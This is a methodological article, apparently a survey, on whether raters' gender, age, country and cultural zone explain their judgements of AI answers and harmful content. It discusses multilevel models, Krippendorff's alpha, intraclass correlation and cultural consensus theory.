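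A study of four datasets found one significant difference between men's and women's ratings. When rating how positive or negative a text was, men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes. This result came from the largest dataset, with 736 men and 744 women. But the researchers decided which ratings to compare after looking at charts of the results, which makes a false finding more likely. The difference might also not appear in thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because it concerns how people use a five-point scale. In another dataset, men seemed to see less emotion in news headlines, but only three men and three women had rated them, so one or two unusual raters could account for the gap. Raters also agreed no more with people of their own gender than with people of the other.

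Gender differences seem more common when the material is about gender. Ali and colleagues used prompts about women and men, some of them hostile, such as a demand to know why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a model without safety filters. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity, and 21% lower odds for stereotyping. The paper describes the toxicity result as men rating the answers "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. Women and men did not differ significantly in their ratings of helpfulness, sensitivity or emotional awareness.

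Safety ratings can also seem to show a gender gap where the evidence is weak. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) opens with a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Among the raters, 61% of women and 55% of men judged it unsafe, as did 67% of those from Generation X or older and 55% of Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards). With only 104 raters, the margin of error on the gender gap would be about ±19 points even if there were equal numbers of women and men. The age gap could also be due to chance. The gap between Black raters (70%) and White raters (36%) exceeds its margin of error of about ±27 points.

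Several other comparisons found little or no difference between men and women. *Personality over Precision* reports no significant gender difference on any question about using or trusting ChatGPT. In Robinson and colleagues' study, women ranked 6 of the 231 pairs of debaters in a different order from the overall ranking, and men ranked 11 differently. The men's figure would be somewhat higher anyway, because more women took part and so influenced the overall ranking more. Among Bhat and colleagues' advertising professionals, men preferred DeepSeek Chat and women preferred DeepSeek Reasoner, but both groups ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet second.

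### Different questions or different verdicts

There is better evidence that women and men ask about different things, as they did in the Danish study. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded conversations between 21 models and people born in 75 countries. It found that women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did, and that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Of the links it tested between people's characteristics and their topics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

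The researchers warn that such differences can cause composition effects, but different topics can't fully explain why people preferred different answers. People with different backgrounds still did so when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

In Ali and colleagues' study, each person rated five answers drawn at random from the same pool of 1,761, so the gender gap in toxicity ratings reflects different judgements of similar material. For cultural questions, this suggests that gender gaps are more likely for answers about dress, housework or marriage than for answers about bus tickets, though none of these studies tested that.

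Women and men may also notice different things in the same text, even if they accept it equally often. In *P1SCO* (2026), raters chose labels for the social meaning of comments on Reddit, YouTube and Instagram. Women and men differed in which labels they used and how many, especially on Reddit and YouTube. Two Danes could reject an answer about family dinners for different reasons, one because the dish is wrong and the other because the answer assumes the mother cooks.

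### How non-binary raters disappear

Some researchers record every rater as either a man or a woman. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES-990, a collection of safety ratings of 990 chatbot conversations, in which all 173 raters are male or female. Other researchers record raters who are neither but leave them out of the analysis. Biester and colleagues did so because there were too few of them, and the Danish researchers left out the three people who had chosen "other". In Robinson and colleagues' study, nine of the 3,234 raters belong to neither gender group in the results.

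Keeping a very small group separate in the analysis doesn't help much. In Ali and colleagues' study, the 18 raters who used they/them pronouns tended to give lower ratings than women on all five scales, but none of the differences was significant. In Bhat and colleagues' study, non-binary participants made 128 comparisons, which would be about eight people at the study's average of 16 comparisons each. Their scores for the models ranged from −0.85 to 0.85, almost four times the range for all participants. The researchers attribute this wider range to chance.

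A third approach is to combine small groups. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) puts non-binary and transgender participants in a single category, although many transgender people are women or men and may have different complaints from non-binary people. People in this category described some answers as condescending or stereotyped. They found the answers about as accurate as other participants did, so questions about accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

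Leaving non-binary people out hardly changes an overall acceptance rate. If they make up 1.6% of raters, as in Ali and colleagues' study, and accept 30% of answers while everyone else accepts 60%, the overall rate is 59.5% with them and 60% without them. An evaluation can therefore look accurate while a model serves this group badly. A general sample would need more than 17,000 raters to include 285 non-binary people, the number needed to detect a 5-point gap in the earlier calculation. Recruiting non-binary people directly, as HUMAINE did for ethnic and political groups, and then weighting their answers by their share of the population would be far cheaper.

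### The missing tests on cultural questions

Of these comparisons of age and gender, only the Danish one concerns cultural fit, and the Danish researchers reported no significance tests. HUMAINE could have helped to fill this gap, because 514 Americans in its pilot study rated models on 30 qualities, including cultural awareness. But ratings of many qualities rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced the 30 qualities to four broad categories, none of them specifically about culture.

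Adding a question about cultural fit to such a study might not have been enough. In HUMAINE, 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% of the overall verdicts. Petrova and colleagues suspect that these qualities rarely come up in ordinary conversations. The same could be true of culture, for example when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

HUMAINE's published conversations include some about food, relationships and religion, where customs are more likely to matter. Comparing the age groups on those conversations would show whether older and younger people disagree more on these topics than on technology. But it would show only which model they preferred, so researchers would still have to ask them whether an answer fit their culture.

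## How much a rater's group explains, compared with the individual

Older and younger raters may differ on average, while two raters of the same age may differ far more. Both differences can be estimated at once with a multilevel model, the kind of regression that Judd and colleagues recommend for studies with many raters and many items. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of native speakers' judgements of cultural fit, so the closest evidence comes from ratings of harmful content and surveys of values.

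### The parts of a rating

The model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + group effects + rater effect + item effect + residual

Suppose Koreans of all ages score a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10, with people under 30 as the baseline group. The average is the score that a typical young rater gives a typical answer. In this invented example, people over 60 score answers half a point higher overall, which is their group effect. The rater effect is how much more generous one person is than others of the same age. The item effect is how much better or worse than usual everybody finds one answer. The residual is whatever remains, such as a strong opinion about this answer in particular. The grandmother and grandson who disagreed about the birthday banquet might then have rated the answer like this:

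| Part | Grandmother | Grandson |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Group effect (age) | +0.5 | 0 |
| Rater effect | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Item effect | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Residual | +3.0 | −1.8 |
| Rating | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Researchers estimate a separate effect for each group. For raters and answers, they mainly estimate the variance of the effects, which shows how much raters differ in generosity and answers in quality. They can then compare differences between groups with differences between individuals. If raters only accept or reject answers, the same sum gives the logarithm of the odds of acceptance, so each effect multiplies the odds.

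The model can separate generous raters from good answers only if raters share items, which the Danish participants did not.

### Two measures of a group effect

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted models of this kind to ratings of how harmful or offensive something is. They started with a base model with only raters, items and a few details such as the topic. They then added either the raters' demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) or their *cultural zone*, a group of countries whose people give similar answers to the World Values Survey. They compared the models in two ways.

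The *likelihood-ratio test* checks whether added effects improve a model's fit by more than chance would. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the ratings people gave. In PRISM, the collection of conversations with people born in 75 countries, adding cultural zones raised the logarithm of the likelihood from −29,743.9 to −29,733.3. The test doubles this increase, which gives about 21. The zones added seven numbers to the model. Seven meaningless numbers would also raise the doubled figure, by about 7 on average, because they would match some of the noise. They would raise it by more than 14 only one time in twenty, and by 21 or more about three times in a thousand, so the effect of zones in PRISM is unlikely to be due to chance.

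The second measure is how much the variance between raters falls when their group is added to the model. If everyone over 60 were 2 points more generous than everyone else, and people were otherwise identical, adding age would remove all of this variance, whereas it would remove almost none if age made no difference. In PRISM, adding cultural zones reduced the rater variance by only 1.4%, even though the likelihood-ratio test gave a clear result.

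### Eight collections of harm ratings

Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. DIVE and CulturalFrames contain ratings of AI-generated images, and PRISM and DICES-990 contain ratings of chatbot conversations. NLPositionality, D3 and CREHate contain ratings of hateful or offensive text, and Severity contains ratings of how upsetting various kinds of online content are. The table shows how much of the rater variance each set of characteristics explained.

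| Dataset | Raters | Age, gender and ethnicity | Cultural zone | Does zone add information after demographics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | No |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% | Yes |
| PRISM | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) | No |
| D3 | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% | Yes |
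| CREHate | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) | Yes |
| Severity | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% | Yes |

The average reduction was 5.25% for demographics and 5.08% for cultural zones. In six of the eight datasets, adding zones significantly improved a model that already included demographics. CulturalFrames and D3 had no data on ethnicity, which may be why demographics explained so little in D3.

The average for zones depends heavily on CulturalFrames and falls to 3.2% without it. In that study, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so a gap between zones could come from the images rather than the raters. For example, the image generators could have produced more stereotyped pictures of some cultures than of others.

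CREHate shows how adding one characteristic to a model can change the apparent effect of another. Zone explained almost nothing on its own. Once the model included demographics, raters from the zone that includes Singapore and South Africa were clearly more likely than those from English-speaking countries to call a post hateful, and Black raters were less likely than White raters to do so. If many of the South African raters were Black, these two effects would have roughly cancelled out when the model included only zone.

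A cultural zone contains whole countries, so none of these figures measures differences within a country, such as between Jutland and Copenhagen. Researchers could add regions to the model in the same way, but Saakyan and colleagues' rule of thumb was not to estimate a variance for anything with fewer than six categories. By that rule, each of Denmark's five regions, or of the five in the Indian study, would need its own group effect.

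### A clear gap that says little about individuals

D3 has the most raters. They came from 21 countries and judged the offensiveness of about 4,600 comments. One model of their ratings includes age, gender and each country's position on two World Values Survey scales, which run from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Women rated comments 0.06 points more offensive than men, and people over 50 rated them 0.07 points less offensive than people aged 18 to 30. The average rating was about 1 on a scale that starts at 0.

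All the group effects together account for about 1% of the variation in ratings. The rest divides as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 0.42 | 21% |
| Individual comments | 0.22 | 11% |
| Topics and subtopics | 0.21 | 11% |
| Residual | 1.11 | 57% |

The gender gap is statistically clear because the analysis included 4,075 raters, which puts the margin of error at about ±0.04 points. With 63 raters, the number in the Danish study, split into two equal groups, the margin would be about ±0.33, too wide to detect the same gap. Adding raters makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but it doesn't change how much women differ from men or from each other.

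The variance of 0.42 means that a typical rater differs from others in the same group by about 0.65 points, more than ten times the gender gap. If women and men of the same age and country were paired at random, the woman would tend to give higher ratings than the man in about 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

CREHate shows a larger gender gap. Women had 28% higher odds than comparable men of calling a post hateful, so if 40% of men did, about 46% of women would. But a rater who was stricter than average by a typical amount had about twice the odds of doing so as an average rater in the same group. Age made no clear difference in that dataset.

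The share of variation between raters also depends on the task. In D3 it is about 21%, close to the intraclass correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier for the Danish study. The variances published for CREHate imply about 6%, and those for CulturalFrames about 40%, measured on the log-odds scale. People seem to agree much more about which posts are hateful than about which pictures are stereotyped. Judging stereotypes is closer to judging cultural fit than judging hate is, but all eight datasets contain judgements of harm, and a rater who is strict about insults may be lenient about whether birthday advice fits their culture.

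### Gaps that change from one culture to another

The overall gender gap in D3 is small partly because women and men differ in opposite directions in different parts of the world. Saakyan and colleagues fitted another model that allowed the effects of age and gender to vary between zones. Adding up its published effects gives these gaps, in points:

| Cultural zone | Women compared with men | Over-50s compared with 18–30s |
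|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | +0.26 | −0.11 |
| Protestant Europe | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Latin America | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| African-Islamic | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| West and South Asia | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Confucian | −0.28 | −0.34 |

In D3, the effects of demographics varied between zones, so a gender gap among Americans is poor evidence about Koreans, who belong to the Confucian zone. The researchers found no significant evidence of such variation in the other seven datasets. But D3 was the largest dataset and the only one with age and gender balanced within each zone, so the others may have been too small or too unbalanced to show these differences.

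This more detailed model leaves a rater variance of 0.40, compared with 0.43 in the base model. Age, gender, zone and their combinations therefore explain only about 7% of the variation between raters.

### When groups disagree in both directions

Groups may judge differently even though these group effects are small, because the models estimate one effect per group and apply it to every item. In the birthday example, being over 60 added half a point to every answer, so most of the 6-point difference between the grandmother and the grandson was in the residual.

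Suppose equal numbers of older and younger Koreans judge two answers, one recommending a banquet and the other a restaurant. Nine in ten older raters accept the banquet and one in ten accepts the restaurant, while the younger raters do the reverse. Each group accepts half the answers overall, so the average effect of age is zero. Yet 64% of the variation in verdicts depends on the combination of the rater's age and the answer. A model without a term for that combination would leave that 64% in the residual variation.

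Researchers can add a *group-by-item effect*, which lets the gap between groups vary from one answer to another. Estimating it requires a crossed design with many raters per item. Saakyan and colleagues left it out of their models. The effect probably matters more for cultural questions than for insults, because an answer that suits one generation's customs may be wrong for another's.

### Predicting what a particular person will say

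Another way to compare groups with individuals is to train a language model to predict each person's ratings and see which information helps. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using ratings from 5,002 Americans who had each judged about 22 online comments for toxicity.

The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members. William S. Robinson described a famous example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than other residents. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Similarly, older Danes could accept more answers on average even if a particular 70-year-old does not.

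The researchers' basic model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. On a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect, the basic model scored 62.23 for women's ratings, compared with 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with the random ones. The group layers produced no significant improvement for any of the four characteristics.

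This result applies only when a model has already seen some of a person's ratings. Group membership could still help predict the ratings of people the model has not seen. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets and 2,614 American raters. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small and now outdated model from Meta, to predict how people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

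For raters whose other judgements were in the training data, adding demographics improved the predictions a little, and adding the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both gave almost the same results as using the identification number without demographics. For new raters, adding demographics barely improved predictions based on the text alone.

The small improvement for familiar raters came mostly from those with a unique demographic profile, such as the only Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. Because each of these profiles identified one person, the model could learn that person's habits rather than a pattern shared by a demographic group. The researchers found no consistent or substantial improvement for raters who shared a profile.

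The D3 figures show that a few earlier ratings from a person predict their other ratings better than a demographic profile does. If researchers know how offensive people generally find each comment, one earlier rating predicts about 6% of the variation in ratings, because it indicates how strict that person generally is. Ten earlier ratings predict about 17%. Age, gender and the country's values together predict about 1%.

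Eve Fleisig and colleagues, however, found in 2023 that adding raters' demographics to the text improved predictions of their ratings, while adding their identification numbers made predictions worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the data or the design of the model may explain the difference. A stronger language model might also learn more specific patterns, such as which groups object to which insults. None of these experiments included the region where raters grew up, which could help more in predicting judgements about food and festivals than about toxicity.

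### Country and social position in Europe

Survey-based alignment, in which nobody judges a model's answers, can draw on much larger samples. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the European Social Survey of 2023–24. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions, 20 times each. They used each model's most common answer to each question and dropped questions that at least one model had refused every time.

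For each question, the researchers divided the distance between a person's answer and the model's by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. If a person chooses 2 on a six-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The person's alignment with that model is their average score over the questions. They then measured how well a regression could predict these averages for people it had not been fitted to.

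Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. That was at least as much as 15 social variables explained together, including age, gender, education, income, religion and whether people lived in a city or the countryside. Country and the social variables combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model. More than half of the variation was therefore between people who did not differ in country or social position.

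These percentages measure something different from the 1% in D3, which is much lower. They describe averages over dozens of questions, which smooth out the one-off opinions and slips that account for most of the variation in single ratings. They are easier to compare with the reduction in rater variance, which averaged about 5% for cultural zones. Country still seems to matter more in the European data, perhaps because the survey covers subjects that national politics strongly influences, such as gay rights and trust in institutions.

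Gender mattered little. Women's average alignment was 0.0095 higher than men's, about a tenth of the 0.0896 gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest, Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, and alignment rose with education. Averaged over the ten models, the youngest and oldest generations had the lowest scores, but some models were closer to younger people and others to older people.

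Scores followed no simple order from town to country. People on farms or in the countryside scored highest. The Danish researchers' remark about men from the capital might suggest the opposite, but that remark concerned judged alignment.

Countries could differ just because their populations differ in education or religion. Wightman and colleagues checked this by reweighting respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the countries' average scores fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

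Some of the variation reflects how people answer surveys. A model that tends to choose the middle option will give answers closer to those of people who do the same, whatever their values. The researchers found that this tendency could explain part of the results for some models, but not the main patterns.

### The dispute over national culture

Social scientists disagree about whether countries are useful units for studying values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared surveys of students and teachers in 67 countries with two sets of surveys of the general population, covering 19 and 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People almost everywhere gave high priority to values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that this refutes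 strong claims that culture determines values.

According to Wightman and colleagues, Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units around which individuals organise, and that their effect is stronger than that of demographic differences within a country or of a religion shared across borders.

A person's country may predict their values better than age or gender does and still predict them poorly. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variation in some value, and one country's average is above the international average by a typical amount while another's is below it by the same amount. A random person from the first country would score higher than a random person from the second about 68% of the time. Yet surveys of a thousand people in each country would almost always put the two averages in the right order. The difference between countries would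 therefore be easy to detect but of little use for predicting one person's values.

The answer also depends on which values the survey covers. Wightman and colleagues repeated their analysis with 21 questions based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each question describes a person, such as one who considers it important to be rich or to follow family customs. Country explained much less of the variation for most models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it still explained far more than the social variables did. Fischer and Schwartz had also found general agreement between countries, except on conformity, which concerns obeying rules and behaving properly. It was the only type of value that seemed suitable for measuring culture as something people share.

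Evaluations of cultural fit often cover customs, and a rater's country could explain more of their verdicts on etiquette than of their values. Two Danes with opposite views on obedience, for example, may both know what to bring to a dinner party. But customs can also vary within a country, as they did in the Indian answers about harvest festivals. Patricia Greenfield argued in 2014 that values vary so much within countries because people adapt them to local social conditions, and the same could be true of customs.

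Researchers also disagree about whether age and gender have the same effects everywhere. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Miles and Yeh, in which the effects of demographics on values varied significantly between countries, and a 2020 study by Vilar, Liu and Gouveia, in which culture hardly changed the effects of age and gender. In Wightman and colleagues' own data, allowing the social variables to have different effects in each country improved the predictions only moderately. In D3, such differences were large enough to reverse the gender gap, but accounting for them reduced the remaining variation between raters by only about 3%. A developer who wants to know whether older and younger Koreans judge an answer differently therefore has to ask Koreans, and needs enough people of each age to see how much people of the same age disagree.

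## Measuring agreement and diversity within a culture

Panels with the same acceptance rate can differ in how much their members agree. If a panel of Koreans has a 50% acceptance rate for a chatbot's answers, its members may have split evenly over every answer, or they may have unanimously accepted half the answers and rejected the rest. Researchers use several measures to tell such panels apart, and the same panel can score high on one and low on another.

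### How verdicts spread over each answer

The simplest approach is to count the verdicts on each answer. In *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?*, Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2024) asked 18 Hausa speakers in Nigeria whether a native speaker was likely to give each of 37 answers. ChatGPT had written the answers as if it lived in the north of the country, and each described a feeling, for example about a son-in-law who offers a handshake. On average, 8.2 participants judged an answer likely, 5.2 judged it unlikely and the rest were undecided.

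These averages don't show whether the participants disagreed about most answers or agreed about each one. Two individual results show more. More than two-thirds of participants rejected ChatGPT's enthusiasm for eating at a restaurant instead of cooking at home, but a minority did not. Under 2% agreed with its answer about a ward who moves out at 18, which must mean nobody did, since there were only 18 participants. Even these individual results are imprecise because the group is so small. If nine of 18 people accept an answer, the margin of error on that 50% is about ±23 percentage points.

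Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, use two ways to summarise the counts. *Plurality size* is the share of raters who gave the most common verdict. *Entropy* measures how evenly the verdicts spread over the options:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of raters who chose each option. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees. With two options, it is 0.33 if nine in ten accept an answer and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if half do.

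Both measures make small panels look more united than the people they represent. If three raters can only accept or reject, at least two of them always agree. When the population is evenly split, the average plurality size in panels of three is 75%.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

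Observed disagreement is how often two verdicts on the same answer differ. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the answers. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers from a mediocre chatbot and 100 from a good one, and disagree about ten answers each time.

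| | Both accept | Both reject | They disagree | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre chatbot | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Good chatbot | 85 | 5 | 10 | 18% | 0.44 |

Two people who accept nearly everything will usually agree by chance, so the same ten disagreements lower alpha much more for the good chatbot. As models improve, alpha could fall even if native speakers disagree no more often than before. Prabhakaran and colleagues saw a milder version of this in safety ratings, where raters judged about twice as many conversations safe as unsafe. Alpha was around 0.2, while plurality size and entropy indicated much more agreement. The researchers suspect that alpha overcorrects in such cases.

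### The same fault, different scores

Raters giving scores may agree about what is wrong but disagree about how much it matters. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had people from ten countries rate 3,637 AI-generated pictures of customs in their own country, with three raters for each picture. One prompt was for a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding. People who know such weddings expect a sacred fire, though the prompt doesn't mention one. Raters gave each picture 1 if it fully matched the prompt and any unstated expectations like this one, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not.

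Alpha was 0.32 for this score, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for an overall score from 1 to 5. These values are low, but raters may have noticed the same things and scored them differently. For example, two Indians might both notice that the fire is missing, but one might give the picture 0.5 and the other 0.

Suppose two raters look at 100 pictures and find a fault in the same 50. One scores every faulty picture 0.5 and the other scores them all 0. Their alpha is 1 for whether a picture has a fault, but only 0.20 for the scores if any difference counts as a disagreement. A version of alpha that squares the differences, so that small ones count for less, gives 0.64.

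Differences in strictness probably lowered agreement in this study. In the multilevel models described earlier, about 40% of the variation in its stereotype ratings came from differences between raters. Nayak and colleagues also had raters highlight the words in the prompt that a picture did not show and explain the problem. Other researchers could use these notes to calculate agreement about faults separately from agreement about scores.

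The panel also affects alpha, so high agreement can be a sign of narrow recruitment. The researchers recruited at least 25 people per country to get a variety of views, and they point out that a smaller, more uniform group would probably have agreed more.

### Five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined scores with group discussions. They recruited 19 people aged 18 to 44 from five communities to judge AI-generated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each story had four short paragraphs, each with a picture. The raters in each community scored about 40 stories set in that community on a scale from 0 (no cultural relevance) to 100 (strong cultural alignment).

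The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. In the earlier calculation of the design effect, this was the share of variation that lay between raters. Here it is the share that lies between items:

intraclass correlation = variance between stories / (variance between stories + variance between raters + residual variance)

An intraclass correlation near 1 means that differences between scores mostly reflect differences between stories. Averaging over k raters cancels out some of their individual quirks. If the correlation is ρ for a single rater's scores, it is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for the average of k raters.

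| Community | Raters | Mean score | One rater | Average of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Nigeria | 3 | 57.4 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Luo, Kenya | 6 | 65.6 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| AmaXhosa, South Africa | 2 | 62.8 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Kikuyu, Kenya | 4 | 76.2 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Xichangana, Mozambique | 4 | 24.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The Xichangana raters agreed that nearly all the stories were poor, although their intraclass correlation of 0.33 makes them look divided. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. Together, these figures imply that one rater's score typically missed a story's underlying level by about 4 or 5 points out of 100. If the stories had ranged from terrible to excellent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, errors of the same size would have produced an intraclass correlation of about 0.94.

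The discussions help explain the low scores. The models had written these stories in Portuguese, and one participant complained that they used the gerund as Brazilians typically do. Another objected to a story in which a patient wore a hat to a medical consultation, which people there consider disrespectful.

The highest coefficient, 0.81, measures agreement among the three Hausa raters, who were all women in their thirties. Hausa men or older women might have scored the stories differently. Training may also have raised agreement in all five communities, because the raters practised on 20 stories and discussed examples of disagreement before they started.

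Raters who gave similar scores did not always have the same reasons. They marked the passages that made a story feel right or wrong. Of the 6,056 different passages marked as fitting the culture, only 17% were marked by more than one rater. Some of this low overlap arises because raters started and stopped highlighting in different places, but a single score doesn't show any of the differences in their reasons.

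Each community met for three discussions of about two hours. In the second, participants discussed stories on which raters had disagreed. They explained their reasoning, looked again at details they might have missed and decided whether to change their minds. This helps separate oversights from real differences in custom. A rater who changes her verdict once someone points out a detail such as a hat had probably overlooked it, but if she still thinks the hat is fine, the community may not agree on the norm.

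Ochieng and colleagues used the discussions to identify eight kinds of fault. One is substituting another culture's customs, as when *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories. They don't report how many disagreements remained after the discussions, which would have measured diversity better than the coefficients.

Five AI models also scored the stories. Their scores correlated strongly with the raters' averages for the Luo stories (0.82 to 0.89) but weakly for the AmaXhosa ones (0.26 to 0.40). Disagreement between the two AmaXhosa raters can't explain the weak correlation, since a perfect judge's scores would still have correlated with their average at about √0.77 = 0.88. The models scored the Xichangana stories 36 to 45 points higher than the raters did.

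### Comparing agreement between countries

Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, provide a good reason not to treat such coefficients as a ranking of how united cultures are. They tested AI models on local laws, taboos and customs in six parts of Asia. In one prompt, a user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral, so a model that encourages the gift gives safe but culturally inappropriate advice. Three local raters judged each answer for safety and appropriateness.

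| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Taiwan, Pakistan and India | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| South Korea, English prompts | Above 0.9 |
| South Korea, Korean prompts | About 0.5 |

The two Korean results can't both measure how much Koreans agree about their culture, because different people produced them. A recruitment company supplied nine raters for the English prompts, and those who answered a survey had a median age of 35. Nine of the project's research partners rated the Korean prompts. Their median age was 27, and eight were graduate students. The Korean prompts also included polite and casual versions, and some that the team had rewritten to sound more natural. The lower agreement could be due to the language, the raters or the prompts.

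Alpha values close to 1 are unusual for judgements of what is appropriate. They could mean that the cases were clear, that raters discussed their verdicts, or that raters closely followed the written standards, which told them what to do in borderline cases. A high alpha is evidence of a shared culture only if the raters worked independently and used their own knowledge.

### Agreement within and between groups

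To find out whether age, gender or region divides a panel, researchers can compare agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues combine the two in a *Group Association Index*:

Group Association Index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

In-group agreement is alpha among members of the group. For cross-group agreement, the researchers use a version of alpha that compares only members with outsiders. An index of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher index means they agree more with one another, while a lower one means they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group mixes people with different views.

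To check whether an index's value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, as Biester and colleagues did with gender. Unlike ordinary significance tests, this *permutation test* takes into account that one person's verdicts are related.

They applied the index to the DICES safety ratings and the D3 ratings of offensive comments. In DICES, the index did not differ significantly from 1 for any age group or for women or men. In D3, it was significantly above 1 for raters aged 18 to 30 (1.07) and significantly below 1 for those aged 30 to 50 (0.85), but did not differ significantly from 1 for women (1.02) or men (0.98).

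Combining characteristics revealed patterns that separate comparisons had missed. In D3, raters from China and culturally related countries had an index of 1.00, which suggested they had no shared view. But those over 50 agreed with one another much more than with outsiders (an index of 2.23), while those aged 30 to 50 hardly agreed among themselves (0.41).

The index can make weak agreement look strong. The older raters' score of 2.23 is an in-group alpha of about 0.14 divided by a cross-group alpha of about 0.06. An in-group alpha of 0.14 means they disagreed with one another about 86% as often as chance would predict.

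The index also fails when groups hold opposite views. In the earlier example, nine in ten older Koreans accept the birthday banquet and one in ten accepts the restaurant, while younger Koreans do the reverse. Two older raters disagree about an answer 18% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so their alpha is 0.64. An older and a younger rater disagree 82% of the time, which gives −0.64. The index is therefore −1, which has no sensible interpretation. Alpha for the whole panel is about 0, as if everyone had clicked at random. Reporting the within-group and between-group alphas separately avoids both problems.

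### Cultural consensus theory

None of these measures shows who knows a culture well. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a way to work this out solely from how much people's answers agree. The method was meant for anthropologists who interview people about an unfamiliar culture and know neither the right answers nor which informants to trust.

They reasoned that people who know a subject agree with one another, while people who don't know it guess and give different answers. Tennis players, for example, should agree more about the rules of tennis than people who have never played. James Boster had found something similar among the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people. He led informants through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. Women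 knew more varieties than men, and women from the same family or settlement gave especially similar answers.

The theory makes three assumptions. Every question has one right answer that applies to all informants, people answer independently, and all the questions are equally difficult. Each informant's *competence*, D, is the share of questions to which that person knows the answer. The theory estimates it as follows:

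1. When informants don't know an answer, they choose at random among L options.
2. Informants i and j both know the answer to a share D_i·D_j of the questions, and they always match on these.
3. On the remaining questions, at least one of them is guessing, so they match 1/L of the time.
4. The total share of matches is therefore M = D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j)/L.
5. Rearranging this gives D_i·D_j = (L·M − 1)/(L − 1).

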